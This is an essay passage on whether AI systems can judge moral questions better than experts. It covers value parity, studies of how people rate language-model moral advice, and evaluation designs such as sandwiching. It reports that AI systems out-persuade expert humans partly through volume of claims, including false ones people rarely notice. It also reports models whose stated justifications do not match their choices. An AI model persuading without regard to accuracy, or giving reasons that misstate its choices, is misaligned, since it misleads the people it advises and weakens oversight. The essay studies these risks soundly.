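The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be *on a par*, meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid job to become a teacher might find that neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a rise of £100 a year in the present job would make it the better choice. For most people in this position, £100 wouldn't settle the matter, which suggests that the careers weren't equal to begin with.

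One objection is that the person may not know which career is better, and that £100 is too little to overcome the uncertainty. Chang answers with cases in which ignorance is a less plausible explanation, such as whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to you. People have authority about their own tastes, and they may still find that neither drink tastes better, even if the tea were slightly more fragrant.

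Where options are on a par, or values leave their order open, no judge can be more accurate than one who recognises this. We then have to change what we demand of a better-than-expert system. Suppose the hospital committee compares 100 pairs of patients, 80 of the comparisons have a right answer, and the committee gets 72 of those right. A better judge can correct at most eight rankings. In the other 20 cases it can't find a better order, but it can still improve on a committee that wrongly thinks it has found the right one. If the committee knew that these choices were open, it could draw lots.

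Chang thinks that in personal decisions, people can give themselves a reason to choose an option by committing to it. On her view, a system that chose the teaching career for someone might judge the career's value correctly, but it would take over a decision that was that person's to make.

Nobody knows how many hard moral questions are open in this way, and a committee could easily abuse the idea by calling an awkward question open to avoid admitting a mistake. Many mistakes are mistakes on any view of morality. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can still point out that the committee has mixed up two patients' blood tests. If the committee ranks Amir above Beth, Beth above Carl, and Carl above Amir, at least one of those rankings has to change before anyone can use the list. A system that corrected only false beliefs, forgotten evidence and contradictions could improve many decisions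 without settling any philosophical dispute.

The contradiction doesn't show which of the three rankings to change, though. Reversing any one of them makes the list consistent, and each reversal puts a different patient first.

### How people rate moral advice from language models

Several research teams have asked people to compare moral reasoning by language models with moral reasoning by humans. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. Then 286 American adults compared the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer, without knowing that a computer had written some of the answers.

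The researchers scored each participant from −10, for choosing GPT-4 every time, to 10, for choosing the student every time. A score of −2 could mean that someone chose GPT-4 six times and the student four times. The median was −3 for which writer seemed more intelligent, −2 for which answer people agreed with more, and −1 for which writer seemed more virtuous. The difference in compassion was not significant.

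Participants then learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and 80% of them identified it more than half the time. Most said the answers differed in word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the higher ratings to style. The questions were also easy, since few people need an expert to tell them that armed robbery is wrong. The ratings therefore partly reflect how well each writer explained a verdict that readers already accepted.

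Danica Dillion and colleagues published a two-part study in a journal in 2025, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first part, 501 American adults rated explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of the difference. Although the headline refers to "human experts", Appiah was the only professional in the second comparison.

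In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned the use of casual raters as judges. He considers it wrong to treat their average verdict as more reliable than the judgement of Appiah, the columnist, who may have thought long and hard about an answer that a hurried reader finds difficult to accept.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly met this objection by including academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release, and showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to bring its style closer to his. When participants compared the two sets of advice without names attached, those recruited online found GPT-4's more useful 59.6% of the time, business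 students 51.3% and the experts 55.5%. But only 11 experts made this comparison, so their result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

In a further experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6% preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. Among those who saw both pieces of advice with their sources, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who saw them without sources. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, likewise found that people agreed less with a judgement when they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Their participants had no overall preference for human answers and favoured the machine's in particularly difficult moral scenarios.

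Trained professionals show a similar bias. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians couldn't tell GPT-4's psychological advice from that of experts in a Swedish newspaper column. They still gave higher marks to advice they thought an expert had written, so such ratings partly measure trust in the supposed author.

Models have done less well when nobody has picked out the important facts for them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) first had 590 people compare six models' answers to 12 published scenarios with the best answers from members of the public. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of five skills. The largest lead was GPT-4o's at identifying what mattered morally, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant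 ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. The result still shows how much a rating can depend on the way researchers prepare the question, and a patient's file doesn't mark which test result is decisive.

### Why preferring an answer does not show that it is better

Good reasons persuade people, so people's preference for an answer is some evidence for it. But Terwiesch, who worked on the comparison with Appiah, told Scientific American that a skilled persuader can also convince people that the advice is good.

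Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured that skill directly, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those after a chat about something non-political:

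| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of the 56 returned) | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the positions and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, an AI system raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, measured against the same kind of neutral chat.

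The AI systems averaged 294 words a message, and the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants hardly noticed false claims, whose share had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

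The researchers had fixed each position in advance, so an AI system could win people over to it without working out whether it was right. An AI system could win people over to a moral answer in the same way. The effect may be smaller for moral advice, because those studies used short written answers, not long conversations. But if people can't detect false claims about policy that someone could look up, they will probably find it harder to detect a bad moral argument.

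People's preference for an answer is strong evidence that it is better only if they would have been much less likely to prefer it otherwise. Suppose people prefer a plain-spoken adviser's answer 70% of the time when it is better and 30% when it isn't. If the answer had an even chance of being better beforehand, their preference raises that probability to 70%. People might prefer a more persuasive adviser's answer 90% of the time when it is better and 80% when it isn't. They prefer this adviser more often, but each preference raises the probability only to 53%. Jiaxin Wen and others observed that training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct, which weakens preferences as evidence in the same way.

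### Other signs of a better judge

Consistency is one sign of a good judge, and people can check it without knowing the right answers. A good judge ranking patients for a kidney shouldn't change the ranking because the patients are listed in a different order. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) mentions research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. That inconsistency counts against those models whatever the right judgements were.

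A judge can be consistently wrong, for example by always favouring the taller patient. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found "near-robotic" consistency across moral dilemmas, far more than people show. Some models also gave sophisticated justifications that didn't match their choices. Checking whether a judge's reasons fit its choices is therefore more informative than checking only whether its choices are consistent. A judge with bad principles could still pass both tests.

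Agreement after informed reflection is a more direct sign, at least for anyone who thinks that reflection sets the standard. To keep persuasion out of the test, researchers would have to hide the system's answer from the people reflecting:

1. Record the system's answer and seal it.
2. Ask a group of people the same question and record their first answers.
3. Give them checked facts, the main arguments on each side and several weeks to think and talk.
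4. Ask again, and see whether they have moved towards the sealed answer.

If 40% of the group agreed with the system at first and 65% agreed after a few weeks of careful thought, and the same happened on many other questions, this would show that the system could predict where careful thought leads, but only for the amount of thought people can manage in a few weeks. Someone would also have to choose the facts and arguments the group considers, and it wouldn't be safe to leave that choice to a persuasive system.

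Judging by later endorsement gives passing impressions time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Most of the immediate effect had faded, but the AI systems' effect lasted at least as well as the humans', so waiting doesn't reliably remove a better persuader's advantage. People may also forget good reasons as easily as bad ones.

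Over longer periods, a decision can affect how people judge it. A patient who receives the new organ and lives for two centuries will probably approve of the ranking that provided it, while the patient who missed out will have died and can't object. If a generation grows up taking moral advice from a system, that advice will be partly responsible for their approval of it. Later approval from people the system hadn't influenced would be better evidence, but they may be hard to find once many people use it.

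To test whether people can get reliable help from a system more capable than they are, researchers can also have non-experts do a task with a model's help and have experts check the results. This design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. For example, hospital volunteers could rank patients with a model's help, and the experienced committee could mark their rankings. If the volunteers did much better with the model than without it, and came close to the committee's standard, the model would have given them something they couldn't supply or check themselves.

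A test marked against experts' answers can't show that a system is better than the experts. Suppose that each of 1,000 questions has two possible answers, the experts get 900 right, a system gets 950 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 855 questions and both be wrong on 5, so they agree on 860 and the system scores 86%. A system that copied the experts would score 100%, although it would get only 900 questions right.

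A more detailed marking scheme has the same limit. Zhu and Lazar studied a benchmark for which professional philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. In earlier tests, models' essays covered about 60–75% of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write the same kind of list instead, the models covered 84–89%. In a comparison with lists by a wider group of 11 models, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. The original marking scheme gives no credit for these extra points, whether they are insights or padding.

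Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so some of the models' apparent failures were faults in the experts' marking. But a model that covers more points doesn't necessarily judge better. A small model with three billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, which suggests that listing considerations is much easier than weighing them.

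Experts could go beyond their own marking scheme by reconsidering every question on which a system disagrees with them. In the example with 1,000 questions, they would disagree on 140, with the system right on 95 and the experts right on 45. Some disagreements would depend on an overlooked test result or a contradiction, which the experts could confirm. The others would depend on what matters and how much, so the experts would have to rely on the arguments. A persuasive system could argue well for all 140 of its answers, including the 45 that are wrong.
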